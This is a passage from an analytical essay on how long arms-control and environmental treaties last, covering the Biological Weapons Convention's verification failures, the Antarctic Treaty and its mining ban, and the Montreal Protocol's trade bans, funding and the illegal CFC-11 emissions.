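In January 1992, soon after taking over from Gorbachev, Boris Yeltsin conceded that his country had been slow to carry out the convention. He banned offensive work by decree in April, and in May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the 1979 deaths in Sverdlovsk, where he had been the Communist Party chief at the time. In its declaration to the UN that year, Russia stated that the offensive programme had ended in March.

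That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's laboratories. They exchanged some visits to civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military biological institutes, and the arrangement collapsed in the mid-1990s. As a result, nobody outside Russia has been able to confirm that the whole programme ended.

South Africa, a party since 1975, also ran a secret programme in the 1980s and early 1990s. It was much smaller than the Soviet one, and other countries learned its extent mainly from South African investigations after apartheid ended.

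### Declarations and the protocol rejected in 2001

The parties first tried to repair the convention with annual declarations, called confidence-building measures. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants, defensive research and past weapons programmes. No one checks the declarations, and a state faces no penalty for failing to file one. For most of the measures' history, fewer than half of the parties filed. In the early 2020s about a hundred filed each year, a little over half.

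According to the Federation of American Scientists, a special conference in 1994 created an Ad Hoc Group to draft stronger measures. The group spent more than six years on a legally binding protocol. By 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about two hundred pages. It would have required states to declare relevant facilities, admit teams from a new international organization for routine visits, and accept investigations of suspected breaches.

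In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said no redrafting could fix it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American defensive research and drug companies' commercial secrets. That December the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year. The Congressional Research Service lists the rejection and the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among the decisions that led some to question the American commitment to arms control.

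Mahley had a point about small programmes. A few scientists in one undeclared room could have escaped every visit under the protocol, and a clean report might have given other states false confidence. His argument is weaker for a programme as big as the Soviet one. Biopreparat would have had to declare many of its sites or conceal them from regular visitors, and the visits of January 1991 raised strong suspicions in a few days despite the obstruction. In Iraq, UN inspectors traced imports that the government couldn't explain, and in 1995 it admitted to having had an offensive programme. But the Security Council had imposed those inspections on a defeated country and given the inspectors far greater powers than the protocol would have.

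### The working group of 2022

The parties did not return to verification for two decades. In December 2022, despite the war in Ukraine, their ninth review conference set up a working group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures" (Littlewood and Lentzos 2024, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*). At the closing session, Russia used the time normally reserved for thanking the chair to renew its accusations, and the American delegation answered sharply and walked out (Tiroler Tageszeitung, *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention*).

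In his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump said that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by building an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how it would work. Software could plausibly compare declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, and find inconsistencies that human analysts would miss. But it could not reveal what happened inside a laboratory that a government kept closed, and the Soviet Union worked hard to keep Biopreparat's real purpose out of any record a foreigner might read.

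The working group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025 and scheduled an extra session for February, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It met again in August 2026, and by the end of that month delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft, Richard Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The talks are further from success than this figure suggests, because every paragraph remains provisional until the parties accept the whole draft, and any one of them can block it.

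The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification on the first day of the August session. The parties also disagree about export controls and sanctions, about when the new bodies would need consensus to act, and about who may pay for them. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions.

The report would recommend creating one body to advise on science and another to promote peaceful cooperation, but it would recommend only a further round of talks on verification. Even if states agreed to all of it, the convention would therefore still have no inspectors for years.

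The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, and the tenth review conference will follow in 2027. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has suggested that the conference should put some decisions into effect itself, since the one after it is not due until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". According to Guthrie, some delegates already wonder whether to work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead.

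### Accusations that nobody can settle

The American and Russian governments each accuse the other of breaking the convention, and each denies the charge. Since 2021 the State Department has alleged in its yearly compliance reports that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme. The public versions include little of the evidence.

Russia alleges that the United States has done military biological work in laboratories it funds in Ukraine and elsewhere. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said there were more than 300 such sites worldwide, but La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes that he offered no documents to support the charge. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June Russia's defence ministry said newly released American intelligence papers supported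 its case. According to the ministry, the papers include a map of Ukrainian laboratories that studied dangerous diseases and show that American officials concealed information about them.

The description does not establish a violation. Public health laboratories study dangerous diseases to detect and treat them, and the convention permits this work. Concealment would justify suspicion, but proving a violation would require evidence that the work was meant for weapons.

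In October 2022 Russia used the convention's procedure for complaints to the Security Council, which is the parties' only formal route to an investigation. The council rejected its request the next month, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. This is the only time in more than fifty years that a party has used the procedure. It is quite possible that the American accusation is true and the Russian one false, but the convention has no body that could establish this to the satisfaction of both sides.

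### Why the treaty has survived

Supporters of the convention usually credit a norm, a shared belief that germ weapons are illegitimate. Many commentators had feared that such weapons would become widespread. Guthrie says they never did, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. No government now openly claims a right to have them. Even the Soviet Union hid its programme at great expense and never argued that it was entitled to one. But the taboo on using germ weapons is older than the convention, and the Soviet case suggests that the norm affects what governments admit more reliably than what they build.

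Another explanation is that few armed forces want biological weapons. The weapons act slowly and unpredictably, they may harm the side that uses them, and states with nuclear weapons have a stronger deterrent. This explains the American decision of 1969 well, but it poorly explains the behaviour of the Soviet Union, which built the largest germ weapons programme in history despite having thousands of nuclear warheads. The weapons' low military value may also be temporary. Meyer opened the August session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. If biological weapons became more precise, the convention could come under pressure, as the ABM Treaty did when interceptors improved.

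The convention may have lasted because it has no formal system for verifying compliance. The United States left the INF Treaty over a specific missile that it had tracked for years. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, evidence of a breach is usually secret or disputed, so governments rarely have to decide how to respond. A government that wants biological weapons also has little reason to withdraw, because doing so would alert other countries to its plans.

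This explains the treaty's survival only up to 1992. Yeltsin's admission that year was as clear evidence of a violation as any inspector could have reported, yet no party left. Unlike in the case of the INF Treaty, the injured parties did not want the banned weapon. The United States would have gained nothing from regaining the right to make germ weapons, and ending the convention would have freed Russia from a promise it had just renewed. The lack of a way to check compliance probably kept the breach from becoming a crisis for seventeen years, and low demand for the weapons among the other parties then let the treaty survive once the breach was exposed.

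Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, warns that agreements on chemical and biological weapons could be the next to disappear. The Biological Weapons Convention seems unlikely to end formally while members can ignore it with so few consequences. It is more likely that the convention will remain in force but governments will trust it less and spend more on defences against one another.

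### Fifty-one years or none

By late 2026 the convention had been in force for more than fifty-one years, longer than any of the ended treaties described so far. For the first seventeen it didn't work, because the Soviet Union never complied. If Russia really stopped violating it in 1992, the convention has worked among the main parties for about thirty-four years. If the current American allegation is right, it didn't work for part or all of that period either.

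The convention looks much better by a more lenient measure. The United States and Britain appear to have kept their promises throughout, and no party is known to have used biological weapons in war since 1975. Someone who cares mainly about use could reasonably call the convention a success. It is much less reassuring for anyone trying to stop a technology from advancing, because one of the most capable parties spent those seventeen years advancing it.

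The gap is so wide because no party had a strong reason to leave, and cheating carried little risk without inspections. Other governments learned of the cheating from a laboratory accident, two scientists who defected and the collapse of the Soviet state. Without those events, the convention might now be listed as having fifty years of unbroken compliance. An estimate of a treaty's effective life based on public evidence is therefore best treated as a maximum, especially if the treaty has no inspections.

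## The Antarctic Treaty: claims frozen and mining banned, since 1959

The Antarctic Treaty has been in force since 1961, longer than any of the other five. Its members have kept to its main bans far better than the Soviet Union kept to the Biological Weapons Convention. No government appears to have built a military base, tested a weapon or opened a mine in Antarctica since the treaty took effect. But few governments wanted to do these things there in 1959, so it is unclear how much restraint the treaty has required.

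### Seven claims and two superpowers

By the 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Britain, Argentina, Chile, Australia, New Zealand, France and Norway. The United States made no claim and recognized none of theirs, as Time's *The Peaceful Pole* reported in 1958. The Soviet Union took the same position. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America.

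Each of those three governments tried to strengthen its claim by occupying the land. In February 1952, Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, and the governor of the Falkland Islands told London that this was presumably "an act of war" (History Today's *A Cold War* reproduces his telegram). Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in May 1955, but Chile and Argentina refused to accept the court's jurisdiction, according to the court's *Antarctica (United Kingdom v. Chile)*.

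Other governments feared that the Cold War would reach Antarctica. India tried to put the continent on the UN's agenda for this reason, according to an American memorandum in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957*. Officials in Washington worried that rivalry would spoil the work of American and Soviet scientists during the International Geophysical Year, a programme of joint research in 1957 and 1958 (Papers Past's *Cold War In Antarctic Not Wanted By U.S*). Twelve countries took part in the programme's Antarctic work. The Soviet Union showed no sign of leaving afterwards. In November 1958 the CIA expected it to add three stations that season, for a total of eight or nine (*Implications of Soviet Expansion in Antarctica to the US Position*, 1958).

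American leaders did not much want to compete. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saying he saw no need to spend money on Antarctic science just to support a claim. President Eisenhower thought the United States would probably need no permanent stations there after 1958. In May 1958 he invited the other eleven countries to negotiate a treaty, which his *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* presented as a way to continue the scientists' cooperation. Chile had suggested a standstill on claims ten years earlier. The twelve countries signed the treaty on 1 December 1959.

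### How the treaty works

*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) covers everything south of latitude 60 degrees south. Article I reserves the area for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Governments may still use soldiers and military equipment to support research, and many do.

Article IV leaves the claims unsettled. No claimant gives up its claim, and no other state has to recognize it. While the treaty is in force, no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does in Antarctica can strengthen or weaken any claim. This removed a reason to build on the Peninsula, where before 1959 each new hut or flag was potential evidence of ownership and countries had to match their rivals' huts with their own.

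Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. The United States had wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for excavation. *Cold Calculations*, a history of the American position, describes how southern countries that feared the fallout pressed the United States to give up that right. It agreed partly because it had come to doubt that the explosions would be useful. Because of the waste rule, after the US Navy closed a small reactor at McMurdo Station in 1972, it had to ship the plant and thousands of tons of contaminated soil back to the United States.

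Article VII lets any state with decision-making status send inspectors to any station in Antarctica, or observe it from the air, at any time. Inspectors may also examine ships and aircraft, but only where these load or unload. The Soviet Union accepted these terms decades before it let American inspectors visit missile bases on its own soil, presumably because it had much less to hide in Antarctica.

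The treaty's consultative parties make its decisions. They are the twelve original signatories and any later member that does substantial research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station. A measure takes effect only when every consultative party approves it, so each has a veto. The treaty now has 58 members, of which 29 are consultative parties.

### From regulated mining to a ban

The 1959 treaty doesn't mention minerals. Rules on mining would have raised the question of who owned the ground, which Article IV was meant to avoid. After the oil shock of 1973, governments began to take the possibility of Antarctic oil seriously, and in 1977 the consultative parties agreed to hold off exploration while they worked on rules. Formal negotiations began in 1982 and took twelve sessions.

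The result was the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, adopted in Wellington in June 1988. It was based on the assumption that some mining might be compatible with protecting the environment. A commission would have decided by consensus whether to open an area, and a committee for that area would then have considered applications from companies. The convention could not take effect without the states that claimed territory, because they had reserved places on those committees.

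Two of these states soon refused. On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign and wanted a complete ban on mining instead. According to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25*, he acted against his officials' advice and under pressure at home, including from the leader of the opposition. Two oil spills that year, from an Argentine supply ship off the Peninsula in January and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska in March, had made the case for a ban easier to explain. France joined Australia in August. Supporters of the convention feared that without it mining could start with no rules, but no state ever ratified the convention, according to *The Antarctic Treaty System*, a handbook of the treaty's documents.

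The parties then negotiated a ban in less than a year. Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), usually called the Madrid Protocol, forbids any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The United States resisted a permanent ban and insisted on a way to leave, which the other parties included in Article 25. All 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991 had to ratify the protocol, and it entered into force on 14 January 1998.

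The ban therefore came about because governments that had just spent six years preparing to allow mining changed their minds. The consensus rule had let two dissenters stop the convention, and it would also have let two supporters of mining stop the ban. By 1991 none of the 26 governments cared enough about Antarctic minerals to do so. Oil prices had collapsed in 1986, so governments had less to lose by accepting the ban.

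### What changes in 2048

Neither the Antarctic Treaty nor the mining ban has an end date, though many people believe that the ban, or even the treaty, expires in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* traces the idea of a "50-year ban" to the protocol's rules on review. The parties corrected it in a 2016 resolution, which the program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* describes. In Helsinki in 2023, they agreed again that the ban does not expire in 2048 "or any other year", in the words of an American embassy statement quoted by the South African news outlet Daily Maverick (2024).

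On 14 January 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, the procedure for amending it will change. From then on, any consultative party can demand a review conference.

| | Until January 2048 | At a review conference after that |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to adopt an amendment | All consultative parties, now 29 | A majority of the parties, including 20 of the 26 from 1991 |
| Ratifications needed | All consultative parties | Three-quarters of them, including all 26 from 1991 |
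| Condition for lifting the mining ban | Binding rules on mining in force | The same |
| Exit if an adopted amendment stalls | No right to give notice | After three years, any party may give two years' notice |

The later procedure is easier, but less so than it looks from the fractions alone. All 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991 must ratify, so each can still veto legalizing mining. Those 26 make up nine-tenths of today's consultative parties, so their ratification would currently satisfy the three-quarters rule as well. Only Bulgaria, Ukraine and Czechia, which gained consultative status later, would lose a veto.

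The withdrawal clause is the more serious weakness. If a conference adopted an amendment in 2048 and one of the 26 refused to ratify it, any party could give notice in 2051 and leave the protocol in 2053. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* criticizes diplomats for playing down this possibility when they celebrate the ban. But a state that wanted to mine could not make withdrawal possible alone. It would need at least nineteen of the other states that were consultative parties in 1991 to vote for an amendment, and any amendment to the mining ban would have to include binding rules for mining. A state that left the protocol would remain a party to the Antarctic Treaty, so its mines could not support a territorial claim.

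States may not rush to use the new right. Since 1991 they have had a similar right to call a review of the Antarctic Treaty itself, and none has used it.

### Deadlock over new protections

The vetoes that protect the mining ban also stop the parties from adding restraints. A separate body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, regulates fishing, and its members, 26 countries and the European Union, also decide by consensus. In 2009 it promised a network of protected areas in the Southern Ocean, but it has created only two. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that the commission's latest talks, in Hobart, ended in October 2026 without a new area for the tenth year in a row. The talks also produced no new rules for catching krill, the small crustaceans that penguins and whales eat. *Antarctic protection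 talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) describes growing pressure to expand the harvest.

An earlier krill measure had already lapsed because China and Russia blocked its renewal. *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (Daily Maverick, 2026) quotes minutes of the 2025 consultative meeting in which several parties linked the lapse to the region's highest krill catch in decades. The consensus rule therefore preserved the mining ban, which has no end date, but let a fishing limit lapse because, like New START's caps, it needed renewal.

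The treaty's own meetings have a similar record. The 2025 meeting, held in Milan from 23 June to 3 July, adopted measures that the UK government's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2026) put before Parliament. It did not resolve Canada's and Belarus's applications for consultative status, which have been stuck since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. China and Russia have blocked Canada's application, and Ukraine has blocked Belarus's.

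At the next meeting, in Hiroshima from 11 to 21 May 2026, Türkiye's application failed as well. The parties created two small protected areas and agreed to improve their exchange of information, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). But China, with Russia's support, stopped them from making the emperor penguin a specially protected species. The meeting's chairman said China accepted that the penguins were at risk but called the step premature (The Straits Times, *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins*, 2026). Delegates also discussed limits on tourism, which brought almost 120,000 visitors in the 2024–25 season, but postponed the main decisions.

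The meetings have become a little more open. At the Milan meeting, the Netherlands, Australia and South Korea pushed for press briefings and wider access. The minutes of the Hiroshima meeting came out on 19 June 2026, within a month of the meeting, which Walters (2026) calls record time in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*.

Russian surveys are a more direct threat to the mining ban. The state-owned ship *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* uses seismic equipment, which sends sound into the seabed and records the echoes from buried rock. According to a British parliamentary report of June 2025, quoted by Daily Maverick (2025), the ship's surveys had identified potential oil and gas reserves of 70 billion tonnes. Since 2011 the ship has spent six summers in the sector that Britain, Argentina and Chile all claim.

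Whether this breaks Article 7 depends on its purpose, much as it would under the Biological Weapons Convention. Jane Rumble, the British official in charge of polar affairs, defended the surveys as science and said Russia had repeatedly assured the other parties of this, according to Daily Maverick. Some of the ship's work has served science, since a study of the seabed's origins published in August 2025 drew on data it collected in 1994. But Daily Maverick found that in 2022 the Russian company that runs the surveys reported it was assessing Antarctica's "mineral resource potential" on government orders. The surveys could serve both purposes. Russia seems to be learning what it might one day extract, but it hasn't started extracting.

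China opened its fifth station, Qinling, on the Ross Sea in February 2024. Some Western analysts worry that its satellite equipment could also serve the Chinese military. A new station is lawful, and members earn a vote by doing research of this kind, but outsiders find it hard to judge equipment that has both civilian and military uses. The inspection system still works, however. In January 2026 American inspectors visited stations belonging to China, Russia, India and Australia, and the Hiroshima meeting welcomed their report.

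These disputes are mostly about whether to add protections. No party has proposed allowing military bases, new claims or mining.

### Restraint before the resource is valuable

The usual explanation for the treaty's long life is that no country gave up anything yet worth taking. *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, supports this for minerals. It cites a geologist's 2018 estimate that extracting Antarctic oil would require a price above $200 a barrel, when the record price was about $150. Ice up to three miles thick covers more than 98 percent of the land, and icebergs and sea ice threaten any offshore platform. The article puts the Russian find at more than 500 billion barrels, but this is an estimate of how much oil may be in the rock, not how much anyone could profitably recover.

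Krill fishing further supports this explanation, because restraint in Antarctica has been weakest where there is something to sell. Companies can already make money from Antarctic krill. Governments have accepted catch limits but no ban, and they have let an important limit lapse.

But Antarctica's low value didn't prevent conflict before the treaty. Argentina, Britain and Chile competed for the Peninsula when it produced almost nothing, because each feared that a rival would own whatever turned up later. Freezing the claims removed much of that fear. In 1982 Britain and Argentina fought a war over the Falkland Islands that spread as far as Thule, an island just north of the treaty area's boundary at 60 degrees south. The fighting did not cross that boundary, although both countries had stations beyond it. That June, diplomats from both countries attended the opening session of the minerals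 negotiations in Wellington. The treaty can't fully explain this restraint, since neither country had much to gain by fighting farther south, but they also had little to gain there before the treaty, when Argentine sailors opened fire at Hope Bay.

The freeze and the inspections also make mining less attractive. CSIS points out that, without recognized ownership of the land, a company could not keep competitors away from a deposit it had found. It would also struggle to keep secrets, because any consultative party could inspect its site. But CSIS considers the natural obstacles much more important, and notes that governments could reverse the legal ones.

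Inspections probably did less than the freeze on claims to help the treaty last. They reassured the United States and the Soviet Union at little cost, but neither country had a strong reason to put weapons in Antarctica, so there was little cheating to deter. Inspections are also of little use in the dispute over Russian surveys, because Article VII does not let inspectors board a ship working at sea.

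The evidence of actual restraint is therefore strongest for the freeze on claims, while no state has ever been in a position to profit from breaking the mining ban. The ABM Treaty was in a similar position in its first decade, but a party could leave it with six months' notice. A state that wanted Antarctic oil would need the votes of many others to lift the ban, and it could not lawfully leave the Madrid Protocol before 2053. Because the parties agreed early, when they had little to give up, they set much stricter terms for undoing the ban than they could probably have agreed on once someone had found oil worth drilling for.

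## The Montreal Protocol: trade rules, payments and substitutes, since 1987

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that were already a large business, unlike Antarctic oil, which nobody was earning money from when governments banned mining there. Sales of the chemicals were about a million tonnes a year in the mid-1980s. The protocol has been in force since January 1989, and no state has used its withdrawal clause. Its members have since made its main limits much stricter.

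### Ozone loss and the chemical companies

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that chemists developed around 1930 as refrigerants. They don't catch fire or poison people, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, insulating foam and solvents for cleaning circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and that ultraviolet light there splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

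The companies that made CFCs said it was unproven that the chemicals damaged the ozone layer. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised in 1975 to stop making them if credible evidence showed a danger to health. But it ended most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. By then the United States and a few other countries had banned CFCs in most spray cans, but other uses kept growing. The Vienna Convention of March 1985, the protocol's parent treaty, committed governments to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in CFCs.

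Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 percent. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and its cause was still in dispute while diplomats negotiated the protocol. Measurements from aircraft in August and September 1987 firmly linked the hole to chlorine, but governments adopted the protocol on 16 September, before the results came out.

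American producers had changed their position a year earlier, in September 1986, when their trade association and then DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs. They expected Congress to regulate them anyway, and a treaty would bind their European competitors too. DuPont could also hope to sell substitutes at higher prices, which made some European officials suspect a commercial motive. But DuPont was still asking only for a limit on growth. In March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs altogether, six months after governments had adopted the protocol and days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well.

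### Limits that can change without ratification

The 1987 text required industrialized countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and to halve it by 1998. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments can calculate it from customs data and the records of a small number of factories, without tracking millions of users. They multiply each chemical's tonnage by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The limit applies to the combined total for a group of chemicals, so a country can cut whichever ones are cheapest to give up.

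Halving consumption would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. The parties corrected this through a procedure called adjustment, which lets them change the schedule for any chemical already on the protocol's list. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries present and a majority of the industrialized ones. The new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after official notification, and no parliament has to ratify it.

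In 1990 the parties replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. A 2007 adjustment sped up by ten years the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to ozone. The parties have made all these decisions by consensus, though the possibility of a vote weakens the position of a government that wants to hold out. Adjustments can also loosen the rules, as one did in 2018 by slightly widening the uses for which industrialized countries may keep small amounts of HCFCs.

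Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which is slower and binds only the states that ratify it. Together, the two procedures have let the parties respond to new evidence without replacing the treaty. The naval powers, by contrast, needed a new treaty to cap cruisers, and it took them eight years to get one.

Governments accept limits they have not yet seen, but they have some protection. Panels of scientists and engineers, many of the engineers from industry, report at least every four years on how much harm is continuing and which uses have workable replacements. A government that strongly objects to an adjustment can also leave on a year's notice.

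### A later deadline and a fund

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person got ten extra years to comply. When the industrialized countries' deadlines moved, the final date for developing countries became 2010. The extra time was not enough to attract China and India, which planned to make many more refrigerators and did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused.

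In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs". If a factory has to replace machinery to make refrigerators without CFCs, for example, the fund pays the extra cost. Its first three-year budget was $240 million, of which $80 million depended on China and India joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since paid in more than $4 billion. A committee drawn equally from donor and recipient countries controls the money. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* lists the World Bank and three UN agencies among the bodies that carry out the projects.

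The parties have treated most breaches as a sign that a country needs help to comply. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The parties demanded a timetable and restricted its CFC exports, while foreign donors helped pay to close its CFC factories. Russia had closed them by the end of 2000.

### Barrett's explanation

The economist Scott Barrett calls an environmental treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Such a treaty needs no world government to enforce it. In a 1994 paper, he found that self-enforcing treaties tend to attract only a few members when cooperation would bring large gains. Each country benefits from the others' pollution cuts whether or not it makes its own, so it prefers to stay out.

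His *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) argues that the Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by banning trade with non-parties. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also had to stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could escape the ban by meeting the protocol's limits and reporting its data.

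Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten identical countries. Cutting CFCs costs a country 3 units and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and pays 3, which leaves it with 7. A ban on trade between members and non-members then costs each country 0.5 units for every country it can no longer trade with. The table shows what one country gets, depending on how many of the other nine have joined.

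| Others already in | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 |

Without the trade ban, staying out is always better by 2 units, so no country joins and all ten get nothing. With the ban, the gain from joining is the number of other members minus 6.5. Joining is therefore better than staying out once seven others are in, and every remaining country then gains by joining too. But the ban makes things worse for the first few members, since they lose trade with almost everyone.

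A minimum number of ratifications solves this second problem. If the treaty takes effect only when eight countries have ratified it, the first seven risk nothing by ratifying, and the eighth gains by bringing it into force. To take effect, the actual protocol needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 world consumption.

The threat of a trade ban also has to be believable, because a ban hurts the countries that impose it. In the example, each member loses only half a unit when one country remains outside, so carrying out the threat hurts members less as membership grows. Barrett adds that members had their own reason to block these imports, because production could otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty.

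Some evidence suggests that the ban worked as he describes. South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods, joined in 1992, reportedly because it feared for its trade. Taiwan could not become a party, so it followed the limits to qualify for the exemption. All UN members had joined by 2009. But members rarely had to use the ban, so its effect is hard to separate from the fund's. Barrett thinks the treaty needed both, because the ban could punish poor countries for staying out but could not make the cuts worth their cost. China and India decided to join soon after the parties agreed to pay, which supports his view.

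### Ozone and climate results

The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The atmosphere responds much more slowly, because CFCs remain in it for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that since about 2000 the level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

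The standard projection is that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. It comes from the 2022 edition of a scientific assessment that the UN sponsors every four years. The executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

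The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the protocol, attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

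CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the protocol has slowed global warming, although its negotiators were not aiming at that. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) estimates that the protocol will avoid about 0.5 to 1°C of warming by the middle of the century, compared with a world in which use of the chemicals kept growing by 3 to 3.5 percent a year. The assessment describes that scenario as extreme. Some governments would surely have acted without a treaty, so the true effect is probably smaller.

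One exemption from the protocol is doing increasing harm. The protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the share at about 3.6 percent. Feedstock use also rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

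At current rates, these emissions could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. That implies a date of about 2066 without them, far later than the 2040 given in the 2022 assessment, so the two estimates evidently define recovery differently, and the delay matters more than the date. In November 2025 the parties discussed feedstocks but could not agree, according to IISD (2025), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

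### The illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 was once the main gas for making insulating foam. Its concentration in the atmosphere fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012. Governments reported almost no production by 2012, so nearly all the remaining emissions should have come from old foam and equipment.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in CFC-11 concentrations had slowed by about half after 2012. Annual global emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Old foam leaks too gradually to easily explain such a rise, so the researchers concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which indicated that the new source was in the north. In air samples from Hawaii, CFC-11 rose and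 fell with other industrial pollutants, a pattern that suggested a source in eastern Asia.

Within weeks, journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The EIA listed eighteen companies in ten provinces. The admissions explained the motive, but they could not show how much CFC-11 the whole industry was releasing.

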